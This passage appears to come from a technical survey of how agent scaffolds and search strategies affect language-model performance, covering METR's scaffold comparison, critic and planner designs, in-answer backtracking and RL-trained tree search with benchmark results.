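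METR compared two of its own agent designs with Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI sell. METR's designs were triframe and a plain loop in which the agent acts, sees the result and acts again. METR measured the *time horizon*, roughly how long people take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. Neither product did better than METR's designs with Opus 4.5 or GPT-5. The test compared whole programs, so it doesn't isolate what the rating step adds.

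Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, gave five models the same questions for AI assistants under three designs: the plain loop, a planner with an actor and a rater, and a planner followed by an executor. The choice of design alone changed one model's accuracy by as much as 28 points. A rating step that helps one model may therefore not help another.

A developer can also combine the approaches by letting the agent search freely while it reads pages or edits a copy, and having several critics vote only before an action the agent can't undo.

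### Search inside one long answer

Reasoning models backtrack within a single answer, so one model serves as actor, critic and search program. For puzzles that can be solved within one answer, such as Game of 24, this backtracking has largely replaced search run by a separate program.

Unlike pruning, searching inside an answer keeps rejected ideas in the text, so the model can return to them later and has a record of why they failed. On long tasks, though, abandoned attempts fill up the limited text that the model can read at once and make the relevant parts harder to find. The model also works through its ideas one after another, while an outside program can run many branches in parallel. A bad opening still hurts the final answer, as Liao and colleagues found.

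Li, Cheng and colleagues combine the two approaches. A program stores the search tree, but the model decides where to search next. In one role, the model sees the task and a short summary of every saved state, picks one state to resume, and writes an instruction for it. In the other role, it sees only the path to that state, carries out the instruction, and then either saves a new state or proposes a solution. If it proposes a solution, the model in its first role accepts it or sends the search elsewhere. No critic scores the states, because a state's value can change when the search finds new evidence in another branch.

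Small models learned to do this through reinforcement learning. On difficult research questions, a 4B model scored 48.8% with the tree and 41.5% when it kept everything in one growing text, under the same limit on how much it could read at once. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, a 9B model fixed 54.9% with the tree. A rival method, in which the agent hands subtasks to side branches and keeps only a summary of each, fixed 43.3%, although the two systems were trained on slightly different sets of tasks.

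*Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies the same idea mathematically, with an agent that starts at the root of an unfamiliar tree and must find one marked leaf. In both projects the search order comes from training, whereas Yao and colleagues fixed it in advance.

Choosing once at the end can still help when the model does its own searching. In the tests on research questions, at least one of eight complete TreeFlex searches found the right answer 66% of the time, so a perfect critic choosing among the eight would score 17 points higher than a single search.
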